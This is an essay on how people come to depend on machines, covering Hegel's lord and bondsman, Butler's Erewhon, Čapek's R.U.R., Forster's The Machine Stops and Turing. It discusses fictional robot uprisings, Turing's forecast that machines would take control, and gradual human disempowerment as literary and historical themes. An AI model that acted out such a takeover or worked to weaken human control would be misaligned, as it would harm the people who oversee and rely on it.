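# How people come to depend on the machines they built, and whether the machines then rule them

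## What does it mean for people and machines to swap roles?

People and machines swap roles when people come to need, serve or obey the machines they built to serve them. Writers have described this reversal since 1863, and newspapers took up the theme when the first electronic computers appeared. On its blog, Oxford University Press (2018) recalls press warnings that thinking machines would turn people into "degenerate serfs" or "moronic button-pushers, lever-pullers, and dial-watchers". The papers also expected job losses, and one article raised the prospect of human extinction.

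These warnings describe different misfortunes. A serf has to obey. A dial-watcher has no craft left to practise, though he may obey nobody in particular. A redundant worker's employer no longer needs him, so he neither obeys the machine nor uses it.

### Three changes that can come apart

Dependence means that people cannot stop using a system without serious loss. Loss of skill, also called deskilling, means that a person becomes less able to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over. Transfer of authority means that a decision passes from a person to a system, in law or in practice. Each can happen without the others, though people often talk as if they were one process.

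A patient whose heart would beat dangerously slowly without a pacemaker depends on it about as completely as anyone can depend on a machine. But the pacemaker gives him no orders, and he has lost no skill to it, since nobody keeps their own heart beating by skill. An offender with an electronic ankle tag would happily do without it, but the tag registers whether he is at home during his curfew, and a breach can send him back to court. A retired bookkeeper who used a calculator all her working life may find that she can no longer do long division on paper, but she has no sums left to do and no longer needs the calculator.

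People still govern the offender who wears the tag, because a court set his curfew and a court will deal with any breach. The device determines only whether he was at home at nine o'clock. But if officials act on every alert without checking, the device in effect settles the matter, whatever the law provides. That is why the definition includes the words "in practice".

Officials who behave like that show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output and to miss what it fails to report. The usual remedy is human oversight, in which a person can check, correct or stop an automated system. A fallback is another way of doing the task, which people keep ready in case the system fails. Two further terms apply only to whole societies. Enfeeblement is a society's loss of the knowledge and will to run its own affairs because machines run them. Gradual disempowerment is the slow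 loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people these relied on.

All three changes can happen to the same person. A taxi driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years may have forgotten the streets, may be unable to earn a living without the device, and may take whatever route it gives. But a claim that one change led to the next needs evidence for each step.

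### Hegel's lord and bondsman

The best-known philosophical model for the reversal comes from G. W. F. Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), also known in English as the *Phenomenology of Spirit*, and does not involve machines. It takes up eight or nine pages, which *The Independence and Dependence of Self-Consciousness* (2009) calls perhaps the most read in all his work.

Hegel starts from the claim that a self exists fully only when another self acknowledges it, which he calls recognition. Natalia Juchniewicz of the University of Warsaw explains that the German word means respect, and more literally that others mark someone off as different and accept him in that difference. When two selves meet, each wants to prove that he is free and not merely an animal clinging to life, so they risk their lives in a fight to the death. But killing the other defeats the purpose, because a dead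 man cannot recognise the survivor. Both can survive only if one of them finds that life matters too much to him and gives in. He becomes the bondsman (many translators write "slave") and the other becomes the lord.

From here on, the lord commands and the bondsman works. The lord has put the bondsman between himself and the things he wants, so the bondsman has to struggle with hard soil or timber while the lord only enjoys the finished product.

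On the usual reading, the lord's success then disappoints him for two reasons. The recognition he receives is "one-sided and unequal", since it comes from someone he does not count as an equal. He also wanted to be independent, but everything he enjoys comes from another man's labour. Meanwhile, the bondsman is changed by the fear of death and the discipline of service, and Hegel thinks he needs both. Through his work he also shapes something that lasts, whereas the lord's satisfaction vanishes at once. In the thing he has shaped, the bondsman discovers that he has a "mind of his own".

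At the end of Hegel's passage, the bondsman has gained an independence of mind, but he does not rule the lord, who still has his house. Hegel also does not write that the lord loses any ability, and the lord cannot forget the work because he never learns it.

Saunders (2025), in *What's Wrong with the Master?*, suspects that the argument that the lord depends on the bondsman uses "depends" in two different senses. In a thin sense, the lord depends on the bondsman because nobody can be a lord with no one under him. But this is trivial, since a man who throws litter into a garden depends on the garden's owner in the same sense. The lord also depends on the bondsman's work, which Saunders grants is more substantial, though a footnote adds that perhaps the lord could look after himself perfectly well and just prefers not to. On a stricter understanding, he depends on the bondsman only if he would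 wither away without him.

The stricter understanding of dependence is the useful one for machines. A family that runs a dishwasher every night relies on it, but if it broke, they would just spend half an hour washing dishes by hand. Reliance becomes dependence when people have no other way to do the job, because they have lost the skill or nobody kept a fallback.

### A machine in the bondsman's place

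In *The tragedy of the master*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2015) applied Hegel's passage to automation. Responding to warnings that robots and AI will enslave humans, he argued that the main problem is that people remain masters, and that automation threatens to make them "vulnerable, alienated, and automated masters".

Coeckelbergh links the alienation to work, which he defines as mixing one's labour with nature. An operator who watches a machine run is not working in this sense. Someone who repairs the machine is, and because repair involves know-how, he is less alienated from it. A surgeon who operates on a distant patient through a robot falls in between, since she keeps much of the action in her own hands though she depends heavily on the equipment. On this account, the danger grows as people delegate more of the task, and even a highly automated tool need not alienate a person who is still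 doing something with it.

Coeckelbergh then questions his own argument, asking whether we should think about technology in terms of masters and slaves at all. He does credit this approach with drawing attention to relations among people, namely who holds power when work is automated and who loses a job. Zwart (2017), in *The Art of Living with NZT and ICT*, sympathises with Coeckelbergh's ideas and puts vulnerability and technology at the core of Hegel's passage, but complains that the empirical side is underdeveloped. That seems right, since finding out whether automation makes people vulnerable requires evidence about pilots, clerks and hospitals, which no reading of Hegel can provide.

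The analogy with Hegel's lord and bondsman fails because a machine does not seek recognition. Hegel's lord wants to be acknowledged by someone whose acknowledgement he has made worthless. A machine cannot take the bondsman's part, since it never fought for its life and gave in, and it does not come to know itself through the things it makes. Its owner, too, has little reason to want its recognition. Saunders cites Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and critic of colonialism, who observed that the master he had in mind wanted work from the slave, not recognition. Masters can also recognise one another while they exploit everybody else. This is even easier for a machine's owner, who can seek respect from any other person.

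*The Master/iSlave Dialectic* defends the contrary view, that a technological object can fill the role of Hegel's other self. Its evidence comes from soldiers who name their robots, protect them, and even risk their own lives to save them. This is evidence that people will grant a machine something like recognition, but the machines in these cases neither sought recognition nor gave any in return.

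Another way to rescue the analogy is to deny that Hegel's argument depends on recognition. Stephen Cunniff, in the *European Journal of Philosophy*, rejects both of the usual explanations of the lord's failure, worthless recognition and hidden dependence. He goes back instead to Aristotle's idea of the slave as a "living tool". On this reading, the lord makes complete control over such a tool his highest end, and so gives absolute value to a possession that he himself regards as a mere means. Cunniff compares him to King Midas. This argument doesn't require the tool to want anything, so it might carry over to machines better than the familiar ones do. However, it would apply only to owners who value control for its own sake, and most people buy a machine such as a dishwasher for the work it does.

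Hegel's division of labour does carry over to machines. The person who gives the orders stops working with the material and stops learning from it. In Hegel the bondsman gains that learning, whereas with a machine much of it goes to the engineers who build and maintain it, who have employers and interests of their own. A user who can no longer manage without the system may therefore depend more on a company than on a device.

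### Stories of revolt and stories of dependence

In fiction, people and machines swap roles in two main ways. In stories of revolt, the machines develop their own aims and take power by force. In stories of dependence, such as Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) and E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), the machines keep doing their job, and people lose the ability to live without them. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), one of the first works to use the word "robot", contains both revolt and dependence. "Robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced or serf labour, and Čapek's Robots are artificial workers of flesh and bone, made by the hundred thousand in a factory on a remote island.

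The first act is about economics. One Robot replaces two and a half workmen. Fifteen years earlier a Robot cost ten thousand dollars; now it costs a hundred and fifty, clothes included, and its labour comes to three quarters of a cent an hour. Busman, the business manager, explains what this means for everyone else: "All factories will go pop like chestnuts if they don't at once buy Robots". No factory owner has to like Robots or trust them. Once his competitors have them he cannot stay in business without them, which is dependence in the strict sense. Domin, the general manager, concedes that every worker in the world will lose his job, but promises that within ten years goods will be practically free and man will be "Lord of creation". Only Alquist, the builder, objects, on the ground that there was some virtue in toil. (Robots normally do the managers' cooking too, but they have no taste,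 so when a visitor stays for lunch the managers cook it themselves.)

At this point the Robots have no will of their own. Čapek makes the revolt possible through Helena Glory, who wants the Robots to be more like human beings. To please her, the factory's head physiologist secretly changes the formula. He alters only a few hundred Robots, but they are enough to lead an uprising. It succeeds easily because governments have long used Robots as soldiers and Robots far outnumber people. They kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. The Robots now hold all the authority, but they still depend on the knowledge of the people they killed. The formula for making Robots is lost, the best of them last about twenty years, and Alquist, a builder, cannot reconstruct it.

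Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, looked for such patterns on a larger scale. They surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a fear attached:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
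| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Control links each hope to its fear. Dihal argues, in the description of a lecture at Cambridge, that the two come together because a machine that could fulfil such hopes would need humanlike qualities, and these qualities would also let it choose not to. This fits the fear of an uprising very well but the fear of obsolescence less well, judging by *R.U.R.*, where workers are already losing their jobs to Robots that cannot choose anything.

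The pairing of ease with obsolescence is the closest this scheme comes to a story of dependence, but a person can be obsolete, or no longer needed, without depending on the machines. Someone who is both obsolete and dependent is probably in the worst position of all, since he cannot do without the machines and has nothing to offer in return for them. Cave and Dihal warn that the imaginings they catalogue may be quite detached from the real technology, even though these can influence how people develop and regulate it. Their categories also don't specify who gets the hope and who gets the fear. In Čapek's play, the factory owner who buys a Robot stays in business, while his workmen become redundant.

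## How could a servant become the master without a revolt?

The idea that machines might take over without a revolt goes back to *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter in the 13 June 1863 issue of *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old Englishman, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He had read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after he reached the colony in 1859, according to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018). In the letter, he applied Darwin's theory to machinery and concluded that people were creating their own successors. People feed the machines, repair them and build better ones, and over the ages the machines come to hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants" without ever rebelling.

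Butler later expanded the letter for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator visits a country where people destroyed most of their machinery long ago. He translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it, which fills chapters 23 to 25, *The Book of the Machines* and two continuations headed *The Machines*. Much of the treatise argues that machines may one day be conscious, using the example of a potato that sends its shoots towards a cellar window. But the argument about masters and servants does not need conscious machines, because a steam engine needs a stoker whether or not it feels anything.

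### Selection by usefulness

Butler begins with how quickly machines develop. In the letter he compares the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the day, and remarks that animals and plants have changed little by comparison. The treatise supposes that conscious beings have existed for roughly twenty million years, notes how far machines have come in the last thousand, and adds that the world may last another twenty million. Its author insists that he fears no existing machine, only the rate at which machines are turning into something else.

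In Darwin's natural selection, the animals that suit their surroundings leave more young. Butler proposes that usefulness to people plays the same role among machines. People copy and improve the machines that serve them well and scrap the others, so the process doesn't require machines to want anything. In his example, the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and clocks would become extinct if everybody switched to watches.

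The treatise suggests that people may help machines breed, as the humble bee (our bumblebee) helps red clover. Clover cannot breed without the bee, but nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system. A steam engine also doesn't have to produce another steam engine, since separate machines make each of its parts. Taylor and Dorin describe this as the collective reproduction of groups of machines.

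The second of the three chapters, *The Machines*, raises a better objection. If people keep only the machines that serve them, machines can never be more than servants, and the steam engine is just an economical kind of horse. The author replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", and that machines "serve that they may rule".

Selection by usefulness explains why each generation of machines is harder to refuse than the last, but not how a servant could become the master. Farmers have bred sheepdogs for usefulness for centuries, and the dogs still serve them. For machines to become the masters, people would also have to lose the power to refuse them, which the treatise attributes to competition.

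### Two workshops

According to the treatise, machines cannot struggle with one another as animals do, so they have "got man to do their struggling for them". A man who neglects machines, or makes do with inferior ones, will fall behind his competitors, suffer various discomforts "and perhaps die". The literal claim is that a business falls behind when its rival has better equipment.

Suppose two weaving workshops share a town's trade, and each owner earns £100 a year with hand looms. Either owner can buy power looms. The table shows one owner's yearly profit, depending on what he and his rival each do.

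| | Rival weaves by hand | Rival buys power looms |
|---|---|---|
| He weaves by hand | £100 | £30 |
| He buys power looms | £150 | £60 |

If his rival sticks to hand weaving, the weaver is better off buying a power loom, because he can undercut the rival and take most of the trade. If his rival buys one, the weaver is still better off buying, because otherwise he loses most of his own trade. His rival reasons the same way, so both buy. The price of cloth falls, both have looms to pay off, and each ends up with £60, although each would have kept his £100 if neither had bought.

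Ten years later they regret it. At the start, they could have agreed to go on weaving by hand at no cost. Now the hand weavers have died or found other work, and the old looms have been burned for firewood. Building new looms and training new weavers would cost each owner £300. Even if both went back on the same day and recovered their old profits, each would gain £40 a year and need seven and a half years to earn back the £300. An owner who went back alone would spend £300 and see his yearly profit fall from £60 to £30.

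The loss of the weavers' skill makes the change hard to undo. If the weavers had kept it, the two owners could reverse the change as soon as they trusted each other enough to agree. Now, even with perfect trust, they would also have to pay to rebuild the skill. But the looms never compel anyone to do anything. The complaint in the treatise is that machines serve only "upon their own terms", and in this example those terms are the other workshop's prices.

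Both owners end up poorer in these figures, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If cheap cloth had attracted enough new customers, both might have grown rich, and they would have been just as unable to go back. Nearly fifty years later, Čapek's business manager reasons the same way when he expects every factory that doesn't buy Robots to go bankrupt.

### Fed by steam

A law might rescue the two owners, if the town passed it before the weavers left. The last of the three chapters, also headed *The Machines*, describes a dependence that is harder to end by law. People have multiplied by relying on steam, so suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the population with no extra means of feeding it. The author predicts "a general breakup and time of anarchy" if that happened.

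This is dependence in the strict sense, and it holds for a whole country at once. But the word "suddenly" matters, because a country that gave up steam over a century would not face the same famine. The author never considers this possibility. He might have answered that such a country would spend the whole century in the position of the workshop that weaves by hand, at the mercy of neighbours who had kept their engines.

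He also imagines a more extreme case, in which people lose every tool, including knives and clothing, and all knowledge of how to make more. He predicts that the human race would die out within six weeks. He may well be right, but this shows only that people need tools of some kind, which was true long before steam power. He concedes this by proposing to destroy only the machinery people can spare.

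According to the treatise, nobody would resist because most people will accept any arrangement that gives them "better food and clothing at a cheaper rate", and because the change is too gradual to offend anyone's pride. On this view, machines would keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and would treat them with some kindness because the machines would need people to feed and mend them. Butler had already put this forward in his own voice in the letter of 1863, where he added that man would probably be better off than in his "present wild state".

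In the novel, the treatise's author attributes these thoughts to people who are content to be domesticated, whom he despises. He never disputes their forecast that people would be comfortable. But they make it conditional, saying that people have nothing to fear so long as they remain "in any way profitable to the machines". The comfort therefore lasts only as long as machines need stokers and mechanics. Writers on gradual disempowerment now worry about much the same condition.

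### The machinate mammal

Only one Erewhonian seriously tries to answer the treatise. He argues that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies, which makes man a "machinate mammal". When a man digs, the spade lengthens his forearm. He calls a train a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once. A man's memory goes into his pocket-book, an idea some philosophers now defend as the extended mind.

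Butler had already made this reply in a second article for *The Press*, *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly, "a drunken meditation"), published on 29 July 1865. It dismisses the view of "a previous correspondent of this paper", Butler himself, who had treated machines as creatures in their own right and expected them to triumph.

The article then gives a history of the human race in which tools come early. An ape learned to carry a stick, and after millions of years its descendants walked upright. With their hands they could examine more things, so their minds grew. Later inventions were further limbs, which natural selection preserved and each generation passed on to the next. Butler writes that we are "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". On this account, it makes little sense to ask whether machines are improving faster than people, because better machines are one way people improve.

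If machines are limbs, then depending on them is nothing to be ashamed of. A man cannot manage without his legs, and nobody thinks they govern him. But the power looms in a workshop belong to the owner, so someone who tends them for wages is working with another man's limbs, and the owner can dismiss him.

In *Lucubratio Ebria*, Butler suggests that the real varieties of mankind are the rich and the poor. A rich man can add a steamship to his body whenever he wants to travel, which a poor man cannot do, so one might as well measure people by the horse-power they can afford. Butler treats this as a joke and doesn't develop it, but it is the most useful idea in the article because it changes the question from whether machines rule people to which people own the machines.

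The Erewhonian defender of machines admits one serious worry, that machines might "so equalise men's powers" that weak people would survive and have weak children, until the human body became a useless remnant. Taylor and Dorin present this as Butler's own concern, but in the novel it belongs to the defender. It also fits badly with his claim that only millionaires possess the full set of mechanical limbs, because he doesn't explain how machines can make people equal if so few can afford them.

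The Erewhonians side with the treatise, whose author had asked them to destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years. They spend several years arguing over a mangle, a device popular with washerwomen for pressing water out of laundry. They finally settle on a limit of 271 years, which makes the mangle just recent enough to be destroyed. Civil wars, which the narrator declines to describe, then nearly ruin the country.

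### Does need prove servitude?

In his letter of 1863, Butler calls for war to the death against every machine, without exception. He argues that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection itself proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

Butler's argument proves that people need the machines, but not that they serve them. A page earlier in the letter, he imagines that every animal in Britain dies and foreign trade stops, causing a fearful loss of human life. Yet he takes it for granted that people are the masters of their horses and sheep. If people can depend on sheep and still be their masters, the same can be true of steam engines.

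By Butler's rule that whoever depends on another is its slave, machines would also be our slaves, since he writes that they are "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". We therefore cannot use the rule to determine who is in charge.

The word "impossible" raises another problem. A person may refuse to smash the engines because millions would starve, because he thinks the losses would outweigh the benefits, or because he likes engines. Only the first reason comes close to making it impossible, but Butler treats every refusal as an admission that people cannot do it.

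The treatise comes closer to describing rule by machines, rather than need for them, when it discusses working lives. It points to people who tend machines "from the cradle to the grave", and to the many colliers, coal merchants and sailors who keep the engines supplied with coal. An engine driver can stop his train whenever he pleases, but he chooses to stop only at places that other people have set, because they pay for his food and warmth. This does look like a loss of authority over one's own work.

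But the driver has lost the decision to a railway company. The treatise includes the question "Is there, then, no spontaneity on the part of those who drive the driver?", but the narrator leaves out the answer, saying it was obscure. Judging by the competition argument, the company has some freedom, but rivals with their own trains limit it. In that case, people still make the decision, under a pressure that none of them chose and none can remove alone. This is a real loss of control, but it is odd to call it obedience because nobody is giving orders.

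The Erewhonians removed the pressure by acting together. They were able to destroy their machines, so by the letter's test they cannot have been slaves, yet they fought civil wars over it. The test therefore mostly measures how hard it is to give machines up. That is worth knowing, but giving something up can ruin people even if it has never told them what to do.

### How seriously did Butler mean it?

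Reviewers of *Erewhon, or Over the Range* thought the machine chapters were meant to make Darwin's theory look absurd. In the preface to the second edition, Butler replied that "nothing could be further from my intention". He accepted some of the blame, because he had expected readers to miss the point and had chosen not to explain it. He hinted that his target was another book's misuse of analogy, and told Darwin privately that he meant Bishop Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736).

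*Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) nevertheless reads the chapters as a satire of Darwin's theory, noting that Butler fiercely criticised the theory in his later books. The dates favour Butler's denial, since most of those books came out from the late 1870s onwards. In letters to *The Press* reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler defended Darwin in the months around the machine letter, indignant that another correspondent had misrepresented him.

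Butler may not have been recommending the treatise either. Its fictional writer ends by saying that he can't bear to think of machines surpassing his descendants, any more than he can bear to think that his ancestors were not human. Yet his whole case rests on evolution, and he has already argued that evolution means humans descend from things with no consciousness at all. The contradiction seems deliberate on Butler's part. Monti, in *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction*, finds both satire and gloomy speculation in the chapters, and doubts that Butler meant them as an appeal to resist.

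In July 1865, Butler published both a warning about machines and a hopeful answer to it. The warning, *The Mechanical Creation*, was an enlarged version of his first letter and appeared in a London paper on 1 July, according to a preface he wrote some thirty years after *Erewhon*. The answer, *Lucubratio Ebria*, came out in Christchurch four weeks later. Taylor and Dorin see a change of mind from the hope of *Lucubratio Ebria* to the fears of *Erewhon*, but it looks more like Butler was trying out two ideas.

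The talk of mechanical life and breeding depends on an analogy between machines and animals, and Butler may have been making fun of people who trust analogies. The points about competition and population are just as strong without it.

Later readers mostly took up Butler's warning and ignored his jokes. Monti notes that Norbert Wiener, one of the founders of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that the catastrophe Butler had foreseen was coming nearer. In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), people destroyed all thinking machines long ago in a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad. Sci Phi Journal takes the name as an allusion to Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*.

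Alan Turing, the mathematician and computing pioneer, had been fond of *Erewhon* since his late teens, according to his mother. In 1950 he listed its machine chapters in the bibliography of his paper on whether machines can think. The paper proposes educating a machine like a child, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. Butler had given usefulness a similar role. A year later, Turing said in a talk for BBC radio, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way Butler's novel describes.

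Gonçalves thinks Turing was being ironic, but with a serious target: intellectuals who feared for their own position. Either way, Turing had a different route in mind from Butler's. He expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" quickly, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on each other. Butler's argument relies on competition and the need for food, and would work just as well with machines that cannot think. In another broadcast that year, Turing mentioned keeping intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". The Erewhonian treatise had already explained why a country that depends on its machines to live might not dare to try this.

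## What becomes of people when a machine supplies everything?

Butler's steam engines still need stokers and mechanics, so the people around them keep some strength and skill. Forster (1909), in *The Machine Stops*, imagined a world where machinery does nearly all of that work too. Everyone lives alone underground in an identical hexagonal room and presses buttons for food, music, a hot bath or a conversation, all supplied by a single worldwide system called the Machine. The story follows Vashti, a lecturer who is content with this life, and her son Kuno, who hates it and lives on the other side of the earth.

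In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people's bodies have wasted away. As Vashti boards an air-ship to visit her son Kuno, another passenger drops his book. At home the floor would have lifted it back to him, but here it stays where it fell. Instead of bending down, he feels his arm to find out how the muscles failed him, and Vashti treads on the pages as she boards.

### Closing the exits

Much of people's dependence on the machine began as a preference for having things brought to the room. But Forster also adds a series of restrictions, and at almost every stage people impose them on other people.

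The harshest rule in Forster's "The Machine Stops" applies to babies, who are examined at birth and killed if they are likely to grow too strong. Forster doesn't specify who does this, but his narrator excuses it on the grounds that an athlete would be miserable in a room, longing for trees to climb and rivers to bathe in. When Kuno asks to become a father, the Central Committee, the nearest thing to a government, refuses because he is the wrong type. People are breeding other people to suit the Machine, which reverses the selection in Butler's treatise, where people breed machines by keeping the ones that suit them.

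Adults may visit the surface if they get an Egression-permit and wear a respirator, since everyone believes the outer air kills. Kuno builds up his muscles in secret and climbs out through an old ventilation shaft without a permit. His mother is horrified that he found a way of his own. The Committee threatens him with Homelessness, which means putting him outside to die, as it did with the rebels of an earlier uprising.

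Machinery uses force on Kuno only once. Long white worms, part of the Mending Apparatus that carries out all repairs, come up to close the hole he has made and drag him back down. He takes this for a pursuit. But the worms also carry off brushwood and bundles of fern, so they may just be clearing everything loose from a damaged spot. (By his account, they also kill a woman who comes to help him.)

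In the years after his escape the Committee abolishes respirators, and hardly anybody minds. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer reach their subject matter, until they discover that a lecture on the sea is just as well received when they compile it from earlier ones. One celebrated speaker advises his audience to get their ideas tenth-hand if possible, because he considers direct observation disturbing.

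Once the respirators are gone, nobody can safely check whether the air outside is really deadly. Seegert (2010), in *Technology and the Fleshly Interface in Forster's "The Machine Stops"*, points out that Kuno meets people living on the surface, which suggests that the air is fine and that the lungs of the people below have changed. If so, leaving was never completely impossible. Kuno survives for hours on a mixture of surface air and air from below, and others might have adapted with practice, but they have no safe way to try without respirators.

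Vashti already kisses the Machine's instruction manual when she is alone, while insisting to her son that she worships nothing. People then begin to pray to the Machine openly, and those who reject a minimum creed risk Homelessness. According to the narrator, people still officially regard the Machine as a tool of their own making. Authority has nevertheless passed to it in practice, though no law has transferred it.

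The narrator also says that the Central Committee announced the abolition of respirators and the new religion but didn't cause them, any more than kings caused wars. The Committee gave way to a pressure whose origin nobody knew. Butler could explain such a pressure by competition between manufacturers, but Forster can't, because his Machine has no rivals. That leaves opinion as the explanation. Advanced people already thought trips to the surface vulgar, so the Committee met little resistance when it ended them.

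The air-ships suggest that habit matters as well. Almost nobody travels any more, yet the ships still fly empty because continuing the service is easier than stopping it. Kuno complains that people built the Machine to do their will and can no longer make it do so. He seems right that nobody is in control, but it doesn't follow that the Machine is, and nothing in the story requires it to have a will of its own.

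### How everything fails

By this time nobody understands the whole Machine. The engineers who did are long dead. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only part of them, and the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's.

The trouble starts when Vashti hears gasping sighs in her favourite symphonies. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix the fault shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it doesn't accept personal complaints and that she must send hers through the Mending Apparatus committee. That committee refuses to tell her whether others have complained, so she can't find out how far the fault has spread.

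People then get used to the defects. Vashti comes to hear the sigh as part of the melody, and others stop objecting to mouldy artificial fruit and stinking bath water. They protest when the beds fail to appear, since nobody can adapt to going without sleep, and at first they want to find and kill a saboteur. The committee calms them by confessing that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. A popular lecturer urges everyone to wait patiently until it is repaired, out of gratitude for its past service, and his audience applauds.

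In "The Machine Stops," the light dims and the air turns foul. The inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station, which is in France. Then the communication system breaks down all over the world without warning, and the light and air soon fail too. In the tunnels, people scream for the respirators they had quietly given up. Vashti and Kuno die together. Kuno is sure that the people on the surface will carry on and never start the Machine again.

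### Wells's heavens and Wells's Eloi

Forster's preface describes the story as "a counterblast to one of the heavens of H.G. Wells" (quoted in Kohn (1996), *The Machine Stops*). Critics disagree about which heaven he meant. Mitrulescu (2026), in *Against the Machine*, names *A Modern Utopia* (1905), in which an elite governs a rationally organised World State, and Tearle, in *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'*, thinks this the probable target. Glenn (2015), in *Radium Age 100 (39)*, prefers *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), whose Londoners live in a multi-tiered underground society linked by rail. That setting is closer to Forster's, but the novel is largely about oppressed workers rising against their rulers, so "heaven" is an odd word for it. Forster may have borrowed the setting from *When the Sleeper Wakes* while arguing against *A Modern Utopia*.

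Forster and Wells disagreed about whether science frees people. Tearle reports that Forster wrote in his diary in January 1908 that it was enslaving them. But Forster's "The Machine Stops" is a little unfair as an answer to Wells's *A Modern Utopia*. Wells had considered that people might grow soft and included a remedy, at least for the rulers. His ruling order, the samurai, must keep fit and spend at least a week each year alone in some wild place without books, weapons or money. Forster's Committee does the reverse when it abolishes the respirators people need to visit the earth's surface.

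Wells's own early work also sometimes presented the future as a nightmare, as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books has noted. In *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller reaches the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small, pretty, incurious people who eat fruit and do no work. He first supposes that the human race solved all its problems and then decayed, because strength and intelligence are useless where nothing is dangerous. Later he discovers the Morlocks, who tend machinery underground. He concludes that the Eloi descend from the rich and the Morlocks from their workers, and that the Morlocks still clothe the Eloi but now eat them.

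Vashti's feeble body resembles the Eloi's, as Seegert notes, but the Eloi depend on the descendants of their servants, so in Wells the servants turn on their masters, as they do in most stories of revolt. Vashti has no servants in that sense, and nobody profits from her weakness. Her people's weakness is also easier to reverse, at least in part. The Eloi's has become hereditary over hundreds of thousands of years, and exercise would not undo it. Kuno, whom the examiners failed to weed out, regains a good deal of strength by pacing railway platforms and holding a pillow at arm's length. Some of his neighbours' weakness must also come from lack of practice, which is why killing strong babies matters so much to keeping things as they are.

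### Objections to the story

Critics were slow to praise Forster's story. Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* quotes K. W. Gransden, who in 1962 found it the longest and most tedious of Forster's stories, and Alan Wilde, who in 1965 judged it too schematic, too fanciful and too didactic. Brian Aldiss, a novelist and historian of science fiction, thought it overpraised and disliked its moralising. Tearle, who reports Aldiss's view, calls it unfair. The story does moralise, especially in the last pages, where the narrator laments "the sin against the body". But that doesn't make its argument unsound, and the schematic quality Wilde disliked makes the chain of causes unusually easy to follow.

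A more damaging complaint is that Forster gives no technical cause for the Machine's failure. The Machine has run for a very long time among people who didn't understand it, and then it decays within a few years, conveniently soon after Kuno's rebellion. Mitrulescu reads the collapse as exposing the fragility of a system that denies its ties to the natural world. That gives the collapse a meaning but doesn't explain its mechanical cause. Forster hints at an explanation when he remarks that humanity had exploited the riches of nature too far, but he drops the idea at once.

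Every machine wears out, so Forster has less need to explain the breakdown than the failure to repair it. He explains that failure in detail, through divided knowledge, complaints that go round in a circle and a Mending Apparatus that nobody can mend. His characters couldn't have told us the technical cause anyway. This defence seems to me good for the slow decay at the start of the breakdown, but weaker for the end, when communications fail everywhere at once. A sudden worldwide failure needs some shared weak point, and Forster doesn't describe one, apart from mentioning the power station in France.

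SF Encyclopedia calls Forster's argument halfhearted because it concentrates on what happens when the machines break down rather than on the horror of living with them while they work. This misdescribes the story, since the Machine works throughout the first two of the three chapters, and officials are killing babies the whole time. But the objection has some merit. Vashti is happy until the music goes wrong, and Forster relies on the catastrophe to prove her mistaken. If the Machine had run forever, he would have had to argue that her contentment was bad in itself.

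Seegert worries instead about Forster's remedy. The narrator mourns "beautiful naked man", as if people without clothes or machines would touch the world directly. Seegert asks whether nakedness is freedom from technology, and whether the body might itself stand between people and the world. Kuno is a poor example of naked man, because he climbs out wearing a respirator and carrying food tablets, and he thinks this is better than not going at all. His climb supports a more modest lesson than the narrator's, since he uses equipment to reach a place where he might learn to need less of it.

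### When the machines keep running

Later writers changed the ending, and several of them dispensed with the breakdown altogether.

| Work | What people lose | Do the machines fail? | Does the loss reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Time Machine* (1895) | Strength and curiosity | No, the Morlocks tend them | No |
| *The Machine Stops* (1909) | Strength, first-hand knowledge, the ability to repair | Yes, completely | For Kuno, in part |
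| "Twilight" (1934) | Curiosity | No | Only in a machine |
| *Player Piano* (1952) | Useful work | Only where rebels smash them | Briefly |
| "The Feeling of Power" (1958) | Arithmetic | No | Yes, for use in war |
| *WALL-E* (2008) | Fitness and self-reliance | No | Yes |

John W. Campbell's "Twilight" comes closest to the story that SF Encyclopedia called for. A time traveller describes the earth seven million years from now, where perfect machines keep cities running even after everyone has left. The few remaining people are gentle and well fed, but they no longer understand the machines and don't want to. Before he leaves, the traveller sets the machines to building a machine that is curious. He has given up on people regaining their own curiosity, understandably, because people who have lost it are unlikely to try to get it back, as they might with a lost skill.

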